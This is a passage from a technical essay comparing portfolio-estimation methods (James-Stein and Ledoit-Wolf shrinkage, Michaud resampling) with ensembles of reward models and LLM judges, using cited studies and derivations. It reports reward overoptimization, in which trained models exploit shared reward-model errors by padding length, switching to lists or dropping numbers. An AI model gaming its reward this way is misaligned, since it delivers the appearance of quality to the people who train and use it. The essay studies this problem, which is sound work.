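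A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94, because their errors became more alike.

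Some of this correlation may come from the answer key, which uses the label most annotators chose. If that label was doubtful, judges who all preferred another would seem to share an error. But on questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8, so the questions alone don't explain the judges' shared errors.

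Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models but measured similarity differently. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more often than random guessing would predict.

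Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is more like a reward model's task. The models' errors, measured against the researchers' hand ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, the 20 models would be equivalent to 1.5 models with independent errors. Noise in the researchers' ratings would inflate the correlation, so the true equivalent may be somewhat higher than 1.5.

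More accurate models made more similar errors in all three datasets, even when they came from different companies. The models in both studies are older than today's best, but if this pattern continues, the errors of newer models won't be more independent. A developer who picks the most accurate reward models may also get the most shared error.

A judge can also overrate a model that shares its errors. When Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers as the key for grading others, this judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. Adding more judges with the same misconception would not correct it.

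### Early experiments with ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were the first to test whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, training five small reward models on the preferences of a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. The five used the same data and pretrained language model, and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

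They then optimized against the ensemble by best-of-n selection, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and by reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the final gold reward was up to about 30% higher with ensembles than with single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Averaging prevented overoptimization with clean labels, but with noisy labels the gold reward still peaked and fell. One model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average of all five. Taking the lowest of the five scores instead prevented the fall, which suggests that the five models didn't fully share the harmful errors.

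Adding a fifth model usually brought little further benefit. We would expect this from the formula, since with ρ = 0.5 the fifth model raises the effective number only from 1.60 to 1.67.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether it would help if the models differed more. They pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They used human preferences for two of the three tasks, summarizing online posts and giving helpful answers.

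The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed on which responses were best. When scoring 16 summaries, two of the largest models (3 billion parameters) ranked the same one first 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't. The next table shows how these models scored the summary that one of them had ranked first out of 64.

| Who scores the chosen summary | Average score | Gain over a random summary |
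|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The gain measured by reward models with different pretraining was 76% of the gain measured by the model used to make the choice. For models with the same pretraining, the figure was 89%, so they revealed less than half as much of the overstatement.

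Even the 76% may include shared error, because all the models learned from the same human preferences. Under the normal assumptions used earlier, the confirmed share equals (V_r + ρV_e)/(V_r + V_e), where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. So 76% of the gain would be real if differently pretrained models had independent errors, but only 52% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that the scores fit both possibilities equally well.

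Summaries chosen by best-of-64 selection with a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90.0% with one whose members differed in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the scores given by the larger model sometimes fell as training continued, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

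The larger reward model used as the evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. Evaluation with a separate judge that wasn't trained on those preferences showed more overoptimization, so the larger model may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures that every member of an ensemble rewarded. When they trained a language model to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. On the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

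Averaging couldn't correct these failures, and because the models agreed, comparing their scores didn't reveal them either. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but extrapolate in the same way to responses far from it. Optimization moves the language model towards such responses, where the reward models' errors may be more alike than on the data used to test them.

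## Does shrinkage help?

Shrinkage pulls noisy estimates toward a simpler target, which adds a little bias but reduces the overall error. Investors have good reasons to use it on covariance matrices. For reward models, shrinking every score by the same factor has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty, so any further benefit must come from shrinking some scores more than others. In theory this raises the total true reward, but mostly by giving up on the objectives that the reward models measure badly. In the most direct test so far, no such weighting clearly beat a plain average.

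### Many estimates at once

Correcting a winner's score means multiplying it by V_r/(V_r + V_e), which requires knowing both variances. If V_e is known, the James-Stein estimator can estimate this ratio from the scores.

Suppose X₁, …, X_p are estimates of p true values, with independent normal errors of variance V_e. The obvious guess for each true value is its own estimate, which gives an expected total squared error of pV_e. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that another method does better when p is at least three, whatever the true values are. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, give the version that Stein and Willard James published in 1961. It picks a target m in advance and replaces each X_i with

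m + (1 − (p − 2)V_e / Σ(X_k − m)²) · (X_k − m), evaluated at k = i.

The estimates move little if they are widely scattered, because the sum of squares is then large, and almost all the way to m if they scatter no more than their errors alone would cause. If the true values are normal draws around m with variance V_r, the factor in the large brackets averages exactly V_r/(V_r + V_e).

With ten values and V_e = 1, the obvious guess has an expected total error of 10. By the formula, James-Stein lowers this to 2 if all ten true values equal the target, and to 6 on average if they vary around it with V_r = 1. In the second case, someone who knew V_r could reduce it to 5. As the true values move further from the target, the James-Stein error approaches 10 but never exceeds it.

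The guarantee covers the total, so individual estimates can get worse. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the method to people who rate responses from 0 to 100 and use the scale differently. For each of 1,394 people, Raj fitted a straight line from a reward model's scores to that person's ratings, then pulled the line toward the average line, most strongly for people with few ratings. These were the typical errors in predicting ratings that the fit hadn't used:

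| Line used for each person | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| The same line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line, not shrunk | 23.73 |
| A separate line, shrunk | 23.33 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting separate lines, and shrinkage added a little more. Predictions got worse for 28.1% of people. Raj warns that if people with few ratings come disproportionately from underrepresented groups, shrinkage pulls those groups toward the majority.

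### Shrinking a covariance matrix

Ledoit and Wolf (2003), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, apply shrinkage to the covariance matrix, the other input of a portfolio optimizer. They argue that the highest estimated covariances tend to be too high and the lowest too low, and that the optimizer bases its largest positions on these extreme estimates.

1. Compute the sample covariance matrix S from T months of returns. It is unbiased but very noisy when the number of stocks N is close to T or above it.
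2. Build a structured target F. Each stock keeps its sample variance, but every pair of stocks gets the same correlation, the average of all the sample correlations.
3. Estimate the intensity δ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to move from S to F.
4. Use δF + (1 − δ)S in place of S.

The third step is the difficult one. Take a single entry of the matrix with true value σ, sample value s and target value f. The expected squared error of δf + (1 − δ)s is lowest at

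δ = (Var(s) − Cov(f, s)) / E[(f − s)²].

Noise in the sample entry therefore calls for more shrinkage, and a target far from the sample entry calls for less. The covariance appears because the target comes from the same data, so it shares some of the noise. Ledoit and Wolf add up these quantities over all entries and approximate the result for large T, which gives

δ = (π − ρ)/(γT).

Here π measures the noise in S, ρ the noise that F shares with S, and γ the squared distance between the target and the true matrix. All three are estimated from the returns, so the investor has nothing to tune. Doubling the data roughly halves δ.

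Suppose three stocks have sample correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.6. Shrinkage with δ = 0.5 changes the correlations to 0.75, 0.55 and 0.5. In the earlier example of two nearly identical stocks, a one-point error in one expected return led to weights of 106% and −6% at a correlation of 0.9. At 0.75, the same error gives 71% and 29%. Shrinking the covariances therefore also limits the damage from errors in expected returns, even if the true correlation is 0.9.

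### The test on stocks

Ledoit and Wolf tested the method on US stocks from February 1983 to December 2002. Each month they took the 30 to 500 largest companies, estimated the covariance matrix from the previous 60 months, and built a portfolio meant to beat an index of the same companies by three percentage points a year while deviating from it as little as possible. The portfolio could hold no short positions and no more than 10% in any company. They measured success by the information ratio, which is the average return above the index divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

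| Stocks | Information ratio with S | With shrinkage | Increase | Deviation from the index with S | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.24 | 28% | 2.26% | 2.03% |
| 50 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 44% | 2.44% | 1.95% |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 54% | 2.93% | 2.06% |
| 225 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 46% | 6.45% | 4.97% |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 50% | 8.53% | 5.77% |

The information ratio typically rose by about half. With 50 or more stocks, most of this came from lower risk, and portfolios also needed less trading. But Ledoit and Wolf simulated the return forecasts by adding noise to the returns that actually followed, which gave every simulated manager some skill, and they averaged the results over 50 repetitions. They also compared shrinkage only with S, which is a weak baseline when there are more stocks than months, because it then assigns zero risk to some portfolios. The test shows that shrinkage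 improves a covariance matrix, but it didn't compare the resulting portfolios with equal weighting, which most optimized portfolios fail to beat consistently.

This method is called linear shrinkage because it applies the same δ to every entry. *Shrinkage estimation of large covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2021) describes nonlinear shrinkage, which separately adjusts the estimated variance of each eigenvector of S. These eigenvectors are portfolios whose returns are uncorrelated with each other. The right adjustment depends on which kind of error the investor most wants to avoid.

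Ledoit and Wolf's 2003 paper also cites a proof by Jagannathan and Ma (2002) that an optimizer already shrinks the covariance matrix implicitly when it can't sell short. For a portfolio that only minimizes variance, the reason is short. The best weights w under the ban satisfy

Sw = k·1 + λ,

where 1 is a column of ones, k is a constant, and λ_i is positive only if the optimizer would like to short stock i. Now subtract λ_i + λ_j from each covariance s_ij. With this altered matrix, the same w satisfies the condition for the best portfolio without any ban. So banning short sales has the same effect as lowering the covariances of the stocks the optimizer wants to short, and those are usually the ones with the highest estimates. This may help explain why a simple ban did so well against more elaborate corrections in the tests of DeMiguel and colleagues.

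### Shrinking every reward by the same factor

Suppose a developer multiplies all estimated rewards by a factor c between 0 and 1. The training objective becomes

c · E[r̂] − β · KL = c · (E[r̂] − (β/c) · KL).

Multiplying all rewards by a factor c below 1 has the same effect as leaving them alone and raising the KL coefficient from β to β/c, because multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximizes it. For example, halving the rewards is equivalent to doubling the KL coefficient. Shrinking toward a target other than zero has the same effect, since adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the best policy.

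Shrinkage doesn't have even this effect in best-of-n selection, because it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Raj proves this for any straight-line correction with a positive slope, and the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses was 68.34% both with and without shrinkage. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels c, so shrinkage changes nothing if the KL penalty is applied separately from the reward.

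A stronger penalty can still be worth having. By the small-departure derivation, the true gain net of the KL penalty is

(c·V_r − c²(V_r + V_e)/2)/β,

which is highest at c = V_r/(V_r + V_e). The factor that corrects a winner's score is thus also the best factor for training, if β correctly prices departures from the reference policy. An investor who multiplies all expected returns by c similarly behaves as if γ had risen to γ/c. In the earlier example with 25 assets, 60 months of data and a known Σ, the plug-in portfolio had an average true utility of −6.3% a month. The best factor is 0.09, and it raises this to 0.06%, compared with 0.67% for perfect knowledge. Shrinkage removes nearly all the harm in this example but captures less than a tenth of the possible gain, because it can't supply the missing information.

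Raj reports that training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0, while training on the shrunken reward did not. The correction is linear for each person, so its only effect for any one person is equivalent to changing β, the weight on the KL penalty. A larger β might therefore have prevented the collapse without shrinkage.

### Shrinking noisy rewards more

Shrinkage can change how responses rank when the factor differs between responses or between rewards. A response with a lower but more precise score can then be the better choice, as with the boxes of coins. The factor can also differ between prompts. In the earlier soup recipe example, all responses are equally harmless, so the right factor for harmlessness is zero, and the errors that normalization magnified drop out of the reward.

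For a composite reward, different factors amount to different weights. The calculations that follow are derivations under the same assumptions as before, and they assume that the designer values a point of each objective equally. If the objectives are independent, each contributes

(w_j V_r − w_j²(V_r + V_e)/2)/β

to the net gain, with V_r and V_e those of objective j. The best weight is again V_r/(V_r + V_e). In the running example, that is 0.8 for helpfulness, which the reward model measures well, and 0.2 for harmlessness, which it measures badly. All entries in the table should be divided by β.

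| Weights, helpfulness and harmlessness | True helpfulness gain | True harmlessness gain | KL penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (best uniform factor) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Moving from weights of 1 to the best uniform factor accounts for most of the improvement, and raising β would have exactly the same effect. Using a separate factor for each objective adds another 36%. It also makes the gain in each shrunken score equal the true gain, so the developer no longer sees equal progress on both objectives.

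Comparing policies at the same distance from the reference policy removes the effect of β. At the KL divergence of 0.31 used for the earlier frontier, with β = 2, changing the weights from equal to a ratio of 4 to 1 raises the true total from 0.63 to 0.73, the highest total any weights can reach at this distance.

### What happens to the badly measured objective?

At the same distance, true harmlessness rises by 0.04 instead of 0.13. The harmlessness score now accounts for 6% of the variance of the composite reward, down from 50%, so training barely optimizes it. If the designer values a point of harmlessness and a point of helpfulness equally, shrinkage is the right decision, because most of the lost optimization was exploiting errors in the score.

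The outcome is worse if the objectives conflict. With the covariance of −0.3 between the true rewards used earlier, the best weights are 0.58 and 0.10. True helpfulness then rises by 0.55/β and true harmlessness falls by 0.15/β, three times its fall with weights of 1. The net gain is still better, at 0.20/β compared with −0.30/β for weights of 1. A method that maximizes the total will reduce safety whenever a gain elsewhere outweighs the loss, and noise in the safety score makes this more likely.

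Lowering the weight on a noisy harmlessness score is unacceptable if harmlessness has to reach a minimum level. In the example with independent objectives, a true harmlessness gain of 0.25/β requires a weight of 1 no matter how noisy the score is. With the noisy score, that gain takes five times as much KL divergence as it would with an accurate one. A designer with such a minimum has to accept the extra divergence or find a better way to measure harm.

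Rare disasters cause another problem. Suppose one response in a thousand is seriously harmful, with a true harmlessness of −10, and all others are at 0. The variance of true harmlessness is about 0.1. With V_e = 1, the best factor is 0.09, which turns a score of −10 into about −0.9. But a normal error with a standard deviation of one would almost never turn a true value of 0 into a score of −10, so that response is nearly certain to be harmful, and its score needs no correction. Using one factor for all scores works well when true rewards are roughly normal, but when a few responses matter far more than the rest, the correction has to depend on the score.

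The closest measured case comes from robotics. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-n selection with faulty scores. They had a model propose 75 short movement sequences for a simulated robot arm, and chose among them by adding a safety score and a task score. A second simulation, which they had deliberately given errors, predicted both scores. They then fitted new weights to maximize the true score of the selected movements.

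| Error in the predictions | Fitted weights, safety and task | Episodes | Safe completions, before and after | Episodes with a violation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in object positions | 0 and 8.4 | 600 | 273 → 286 | 51 → 55 |
| Arm responds too weakly | 6.8 and 5.4 | 570 | 309 → 278 | 18 → 29 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 5.8 and 12.1 | 570 | 298 → 307 | 31 → 25 |

When the predicted positions were noisy, the fitted safety weight was exactly zero. Violations hardly changed, and the difference of four episodes could easily be chance. The researchers also measured that result on the same tasks they used to fit the weights. For the other two rows, they fitted the weights on only three tasks and tested them on 57 others. Outcomes got worse in one row and slightly better in the other. The new weights also changed how sharply the method favoured the top candidate, so the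 table doesn't isolate the effect of changing the balance between safety and task. Khattar and colleagues conclude that correcting the weights is not a general fix.

Making safety a strict requirement didn't solve the problem either. When the choice was limited to movements that the noisy simulation predicted to be safe, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger search found more movements that were unsafe but looked safe.

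### A test with five judges

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining the scores of five reward models. Each rule picked one of 32 candidate answers to each problem in GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. One rule used a covariance matrix shrunk by Ledoit and Wolf's method to find the nonnegative weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. The researchers fitted the weights on 120 problems and tested them on 120 others.

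| Rule | Correct answers selected, out of 120 | Difference from the plain average, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 | −2.5 (−6.7 to 0.8) |
| CARE, which models shared influences on the scores | 11 | −0.8 (−5.0 to 3.3) |
| Plain average | 12 | – |
| Ledoit-Wolf weights | 13 | 0.8 (−1.7 to 4.2) |

The remaining two rules, one of which took the lowest score and the other of which subtracted a penalty for disagreement, did no better than the Ledoit-Wolf weights. Every interval includes zero, so no rule was clearly better or worse than the plain average.

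The rules differed more in how much they overstated the quality of the selected answer. The best single model overstated it by 0.104 more than the plain average did (interval 0.067 to 0.144). The Ledoit-Wolf weights were the only alternative that did no worse than the average, with a difference of −0.018 (interval −0.049 to 0.009).

This is weak evidence against Ledoit-Wolf weights. A perfect selector would have found 44 correct answers, so every rule missed most of the possible improvement. The interval also includes a gain of four points on a base of ten. The test covered one task and one small language model, which got 3% of its answers right. Afrin and Shihab didn't try the same weights without shrinkage, so the result is more about covariance weighting than about shrinkage.

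### Why might many criteria be different?

Even knowing the best weights exactly couldn't have helped much with five similar models. Suppose their shared error has a variance of 0.5 and their own errors have variances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. A plain average has an error variance of 0.60, and the best weights lower it only to 0.59. The gain is small because weights that sum to one leave the shared error unchanged, and a plain average already cancels most of the models' own errors.

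There was also little estimation error for shrinkage to repair. A covariance matrix for five models has 15 distinct entries, whereas one for 500 stocks has 125,250. Finding the weights that minimize variance is equivalent to a regression with J − 1 coefficients, so for normal errors and L independent labelled examples, estimating the weights multiplies the error variance on new examples by

(L − 2)/(L − J − 1)

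on average. For five models and 120 examples this is 1.04. The ban on negative weights, which is itself a form of shrinkage, should lower it further.

A developer might grade responses on a rubric of 50 criteria but have people's overall ratings for only 60 responses. The same formula gives 6.4 in this case, so unshrunk weights would probably be much worse than equal ones. Shrinking them toward equal weights could use what the ratings show about the criteria without relying on them too heavily. This is an argument, not a measured result. Rubric criteria also measure different things, so the weights would have to predict the overall rating as well as cancel errors.

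*AGORA* (2026) offers some indirect support for shrinkage. It estimates the reliability of each language-model judge from small sets of evaluations, using a prior that pulls the estimates together. The combined score's rank correlation with the reference ratings was 0.556 on summaries and 0.705 on conversations, compared with 0.521 and 0.672 for a plain average. Most of the gain came from weighting the judges, and the prior added only 0.003 on summaries and 0.008 on conversations. When the researchers added two adversarial judges, the prior's contribution rose to 0.008 and 0.017. A higher rank correlation on a fixed set of responses doesn't guarantee better results once an optimizer searches for high scores.

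In a test with 18 judges ranking 45 models, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that giving unreliable judges less weight helped most when there were few judges or few comparisons. *JudgeMoE* (2026) uses weights based on the covariance of judges' errors as a baseline, and describes them as the strongest combination with the same weights for every example. Both results suggest that weighting can help when judges differ a lot in quality.

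Weights can also do harm when the developer has no labels. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from how often the judges agree. On one dataset it was right 70.7% of the time, less often than a majority vote. The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, but these judges often agreed because they shared an error. A developer who estimates V_e from disagreement among reward models makes a similar mistake and will shrink too little.

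### Shrinkage of training baselines

Several recent methods use James-Stein shrinkage in reinforcement learning for another purpose, to reduce noise in the baseline that the training algorithm subtracts from each reward. The baseline is usually the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. This average is very noisy with only four responses per prompt, so Zeng and colleagues pull it toward the average reward over all prompts in the batch. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives a similar baseline as a posterior mean.

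Better baselines make training more efficient. In four of Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the variance of the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) fell by 11% to 67%. With a learned reward model, the trained model's win rate on one benchmark rose from 55.3% to 56.7%.

But the baseline doesn't change the training objective. The gradient multiplies each response's reward by the gradient of log π(y | x). The average of this second factor over responses is zero, because it equals the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. Training still maximizes r̂, including its errors, and may reach those errors sooner because the gradient is less noisy.

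## Does resampling help?

Resampling redraws the inputs many times, optimizes for each draw and averages the solutions. In simulations it often improves on a plain mean-variance optimizer that can't sell short, but tests on market data show little benefit and no clear advantage over shrinkage. For language models, averaging policies trained on different reward models either gives the same result as averaging the reward models first or favours responses on which the reward models disagree.

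### Michaud's procedure

Richard Michaud described the method in a 1998 book. Frahm (2014), in *A Theoretical Foundation of Portfolio Resampling*, sets out the steps:

1. Estimate the expected returns μ̂ and the covariance matrix Σ̂ from T months of returns.
2. Draw an artificial history of T months from a normal distribution with these values, and estimate both inputs again from that history.
3. With the new inputs, compute 101 portfolios, ranging from the one with the lowest variance to the one with the highest expected return. No weight may be negative, and the weights sum to one.
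4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 sets of portfolios.
5. Average the weights of the 500 portfolios at each position in the range.
6. Among the 101 averaged portfolios, choose the one that the mean-variance objective rates highest under the original estimates.

The two nearly identical assets from the earlier example have a correlation of 0.9, estimated returns of 9% and 8%, and true returns of 8%. An investor who ignores risk and can't sell short would put everything into the first asset. With five years of data, the difference between the two average returns has a standard error of four points, so the first asset has the higher return in about 60% of the resampled draws. If the investor picks the asset with the higher return in each draw, the average portfolio has about 60% in the first asset and 40% in the second, which is close to the even split that carries the least risk.

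Michaud and Michaud illustrate the method with 20 large US stocks. In the riskier half of the range, the ordinary optimizer's portfolios never contained more than seven of them, and three stocks didn't appear in any portfolio. The resampled portfolios included all 20. The strength of the effect depends on the length of the artificial histories. Very long histories reproduce the original estimates and the original portfolio, while very short ones lead to something like equal weighting. Choosing the length is therefore much like choosing the intensity of shrinkage.

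### What happens without constraints?

If the investor knows Σ and faces no limits on positions, resampling does nothing. The best weights are then Σ⁻¹μ̂/γ, which is linear in the estimated returns. The redrawn returns average μ̂, so the weights computed from them average

Σ⁻¹μ̂/γ,

which is the portfolio the investor started with. Frahm gives this proof, and Michaud and Michaud agree that their method brings no improvement when positions have no limits.

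Redrawing the covariances as well can inflate positions further. In the earlier example with 25 assets and 60 months of data, estimating Σ made positions 1.8 times too large on average, and by the same formula redrawing it would multiply them by another 1.8. This second factor is a derivation, not a published finding about resampling. *Resampling vs. Shrinkage for Benchmarked Managers* (Wolf, 2007) shows that the extra factor cancels if the investor sets a target return instead of a risk aversion. The resampled portfolio is then almost the same as the original one.

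The effect therefore comes mainly from the constraints. Wolf gives the example of a stock that the optimizer would short if it could, but whose weight is held at zero by the ban on short sales. Its weight stays at zero in draws where it looks even worse and becomes positive in others where it looks better, so its average weight is above zero. Similarly, a stock that looked good enough in the original data to reach its upper limit can only lose weight in the draws.

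Frahm also explains why averaging can help. Suppose an investor's weights vary with the noise in the data and are unrelated to the returns that follow. Replacing them with their average leaves the expected return unchanged, because return is linear in the weights. It lowers the expected penalty for variance, because that penalty is quadratic and large swings raise it more than small ones reduce it. Since the true average is unknown, resampling approximates it with draws centred on the estimates. This can introduce a bias, so resampling helps only if the fall in variance outweighs it.

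### Why do volatile assets gain weight?

Scherer (2002) pointed out in *Portfolio Resampling* that when negative weights are banned, resampling adds more weight to an asset the more volatile it is. A volatile asset has very good average returns in some draws and very bad ones in others. It gets a large weight in the good draws, but its weight can't fall below zero in the bad ones to compensate.

Suppose one asset returns 8% with certainty and another has an estimated return of 4%, based on five years of data. An investor who looks only at return should hold none of the second asset, but resampling gives it a weight equal to the share of draws in which its average return exceeds 8%.

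| Volatility of the second asset | Its weight after resampling |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 41% |

Michaud and Michaud (2004), in *Resampled Efficiency™ Fallacies*, accept an extreme version of this. When they gave Canadian stocks an estimated return of 0.5% and a volatility of 10,000%, the riskiest resampled portfolio held about 50% in Canada. They reply that investors shouldn't choose that portfolio, because along the range of averaged portfolios the estimated return rises with risk only up to a critical point, then falls. Canada's weight at that point never exceeded 2%. They add that few investors would include such an asset at all.

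This answer is reasonable for someone who carries out the sixth step and checks the averaged portfolios against the original estimates. In the table, that check would rule out any holding of the second asset, because the asset lowers the estimated return and adds risk. But the bias remains in milder cases, and Scherer advises caution with aggressive portfolios.

A further objection from Scherer, which is harder to answer, is that all the draws come from the same μ̂ and Σ̂, so all the resampled portfolios inherit the errors in those estimates. If a stock had a lucky decade, it will look good in most of the 500 artificial histories too. Resampling can show how uncertain the estimates are, but not whether they are too high or too low.

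### Tests against shrinkage and Bayesian methods

The best-known test of resampling was co-written by Markowitz.

In *Resampled Frontiers vs Diffuse Bayes* (2003), Markowitz and Usmen compared Michaud's method with ordinary optimization using Bayesian estimates. These estimates started from a diffuse prior, which favours no particular values in advance. The researchers simulated ten sets of true values for eight asset classes, drew 100 histories from each set, and applied both methods to every history. To their surprise, Michaud's method did better on average.

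Harvey, Liechty and Liechty (2008), in *Bayes vs. Resampling*, replayed the game. They argued that a rough approximation had handicapped the Bayesian player, and they got sharply different results with a more standard algorithm. Michaud and Michaud (2008), in *Defense of Markowitz-Usmen*, describe the replay as roughly a tie, and blame a faster but less precise way of matching portfolios across draws. Harvey and colleagues also proposed a new game that scored portfolios by the returns a Bayesian would predict from the history, instead of by the true values. The Bayesian player always won. Michaud and Michaud object that this scoring comes close to treating the history as the truth. The objection is sound, because the Bayesian player was optimizing for the same predictions that decided the score.

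Scherer (2006) also reversed the 2003 result in *A note on the out-of-sample performance of resampled efficiency*, but concluded that such comparisons show little about which method is better. This is because for any set of true values, some prior will beat resampling, and for any prior, resampling will win under some set of true values.

Market data avoid this problem, although one history gives only one result. Wolf repeated the test that he and Ledoit had used for shrinkage, with the 30 largest US stocks from 1983 to 2002. These are the information ratios:

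| Target return above the index | Sample covariances | Resampling | Shrinkage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 3 points | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 6 points | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

Shrinkage did better than resampling at every target, and adding resampling to shrinkage lowered the ratio slightly. Wolf co-invented the shrinkage method. His version of resampling redrew only the covariances, so the test doesn't show how resampling handles errors in expected returns, which usually do more damage than errors in covariances.

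In *Portfolio choice and estimation risk*, Herold and Maurer (2002) redrew both inputs. They tested portfolios of the stock indexes of Germany, Japan, the UK and the US from 1992 to 2001, using four lengths of past data and three levels of risk aversion. Resampling had a higher Sharpe ratio than plain optimization in only one of the 12 combinations. A Bayesian method that shrinks expected returns did best when data were scarce. With 30 months of data and high risk aversion, its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.117, compared with 0.085 for plain optimization and 0.065 for equal weighting.

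The largest comparison is also the most disputed. Becker, Gürtler and Hibbeln (2015), in *Markowitz versus Michaud*, tested plain and resampled optimization with many estimators and constraints. Plain optimization performed better on average, but the choice of estimator and constraints mattered much more than the choice of optimizer. Michaud, Michaud and Esch (2015), in *Comment on “Markowitz versus Michaud”*, replied that the study had implemented resampling incorrectly and that two of its three settings were irrelevant to the method.

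Becker and colleagues then published corrected results. Michaud and colleagues pointed out in a second rejoinder, *Reply to “Reply to ‘Comment on “Markowitz versus Michaud”’”* (2017), that the corrected results still showed a significant difference between resampled and ordinary portfolios under equal weighting, where the two should be identical. Two comparisons between other estimators had also changed direction, although the correction shouldn't have affected them. Michaud and colleagues sell resampling, but the faults they found are specific and make the study weak evidence for either side.

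Frahm offers an explanation for why resampling does well in simulations and less well on market data. Most simulations assume that past returns don't help predict which months will be good, so all variation in the weights is noise and averaging removes it. Some real investors have informative forecasts, so part of the variation in their weights is useful. Frahm cites an earlier study in which resampling improved strategies based on long-run averages but often harmed those that used changing forecasts.

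### Averaging trained policies

The equivalent procedure for a language model would be to redraw the human comparisons many times, fit a reward model to each draw, train a policy against each reward model, and average the policies. The result depends on how the developer averages them. The calculations below are derivations from the exact solution for the trained policy.

Let r̂₁, …, r̂_J be the scores of J reward models and r̄ their average. The policy trained on model j is

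π_j(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂_j(y)/β) / Z_j.

One option is to average the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives

log π_ref(y) + r̄(y)/β − (average of log Z_j).

The last term is the same for every response, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes it and leaves exactly the policy for the average reward r̄. This matches the unconstrained portfolio, because the log-probability is linear in the reward, just as the portfolio weight is linear in the expected return. Training J policies and averaging them in this way gives the same result as training one policy on the average reward, but takes J times as much compute.

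The other option is to average the probabilities themselves, which a developer can do by picking one of the J policies at random for each prompt. Probabilities can't fall below zero, and they grow exponentially with the score. A high score from one model therefore adds more probability than an equally low score from another removes, which is Scherer's effect.

If a response's scores are normally distributed across many reward models with variance s², and the constants Z_j are about equal, the mixture treats the response as if its reward were

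r̄ + s²/(2β).

Disagreement therefore adds a bonus. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the bonus is 0.25 points at β = 0.5 and 1.25 points at β = 0.1. Pessimism would instead penalize disagreement. The bonus disappears with a very strong KL penalty, because a policy's probabilities are then nearly linear in the scores and both kinds of average give the same result.

### Ten responses and two reward models

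Suppose the reference policy gives ten responses the same probability, and β = 0.5. Two reward models both give a score of 1 to the same nine responses. The first model gives the tenth response a 2, and the second gives it a 0.

The average reward is 1 for all ten responses, so a policy trained on it keeps each one at 10%. Under the first model alone, the disputed response has probability

e⁴/(e⁴ + 9e²) = 45.1%,

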